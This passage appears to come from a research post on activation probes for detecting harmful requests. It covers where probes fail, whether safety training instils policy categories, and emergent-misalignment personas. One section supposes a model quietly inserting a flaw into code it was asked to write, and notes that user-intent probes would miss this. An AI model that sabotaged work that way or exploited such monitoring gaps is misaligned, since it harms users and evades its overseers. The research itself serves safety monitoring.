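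A probe can't always detect what a policy defines as harmful, because the definition can depend on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic's cyber rules block searches for software flaws that other widely available models couldn't easily find. If a competitor releases a better model, the correct label for a request can change from "block" to "allow" even though the request and Claude's activations stay the same. Under the same rules, whether a use of many techniques is legitimate or harmful depends on the user's authorisation. If 90 authorised consultants and 10 criminals send identical text, a probe gives all 100 requests the same score, so it makes at least 10 mistakes however well it is trained. Only information from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, can reduce that number.

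### Has safety training taught models the policy?

The model's categories and the policy's may be the same if safety training has taught the model to use the policy's categories as its own, as fine-tuning did with part-of-speech tags in BERT.

The evidence is mixed. Maruyama and Pace found that their harm directions in Olmo 3 shifted most during the first stage of fine-tuning after pretraining, and the directions for privacy and hate speech moved closer to general harm. We might expect this if training had taught the model to treat different violations alike, but the same stage also taught it to follow instructions in general, and every direction shifted at once. Wang and colleagues found that their probes generalised about as badly on models after such training as on models before it. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness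 signal, so what a model learns about refusing may leave its representation of harm mostly intact.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on policies that disagree, for example about scams and network tests. If the policies become the models' own categories, each policy's labels should become easier to extract from the copy trained on that policy. Steering that copy along the probe's direction should also change its decisions about scams or network tests without changing its general willingness to refuse.

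### The user's intent and the model's

All these probes concern harmful requests or conversations, and "harmful intent" in this research usually means the user's intent. But a model could pursue a harmful aim of its own during a harmless task, such as by quietly adding a flaw to software that a user asked it to write. A probe trained on users' requests would not be trained to detect this, and it could flag a model that is explaining an attack to help a user defend against it.

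Probes for harmful behaviour and for a model's description of itself may detect different things. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compared six models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data, extracting one direction for harmful behaviour and another for how each model assessed itself. The self-assessment directions had a cosine similarity of 0.89 between the models trained on legal and security data, but only 0.13 between those trained on risky financial advice and insecure code. A probe built from one misbehaving model's account of itself might therefore work poorly on another.

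Labels for a model's own intent would have to come from evidence about its goals, such as whether it changes its plan when a harmful outcome is no longer available. A written policy can't provide these labels because it can only establish which requests a company wants to block.
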